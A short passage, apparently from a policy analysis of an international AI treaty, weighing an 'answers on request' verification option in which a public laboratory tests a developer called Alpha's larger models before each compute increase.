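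The "answers on request" option gives the best result in this example, partly because the example assumes that there is a public laboratory with enough skilled staff and that Alpha has already tested its larger models. If the results could lead to a stricter limit, Alpha might stop testing, so the treaty would have to require a test before each increase in compute. Alpha's home government would also have to let the laboratory's staff in, even if it wanted Alpha to keep its lead.
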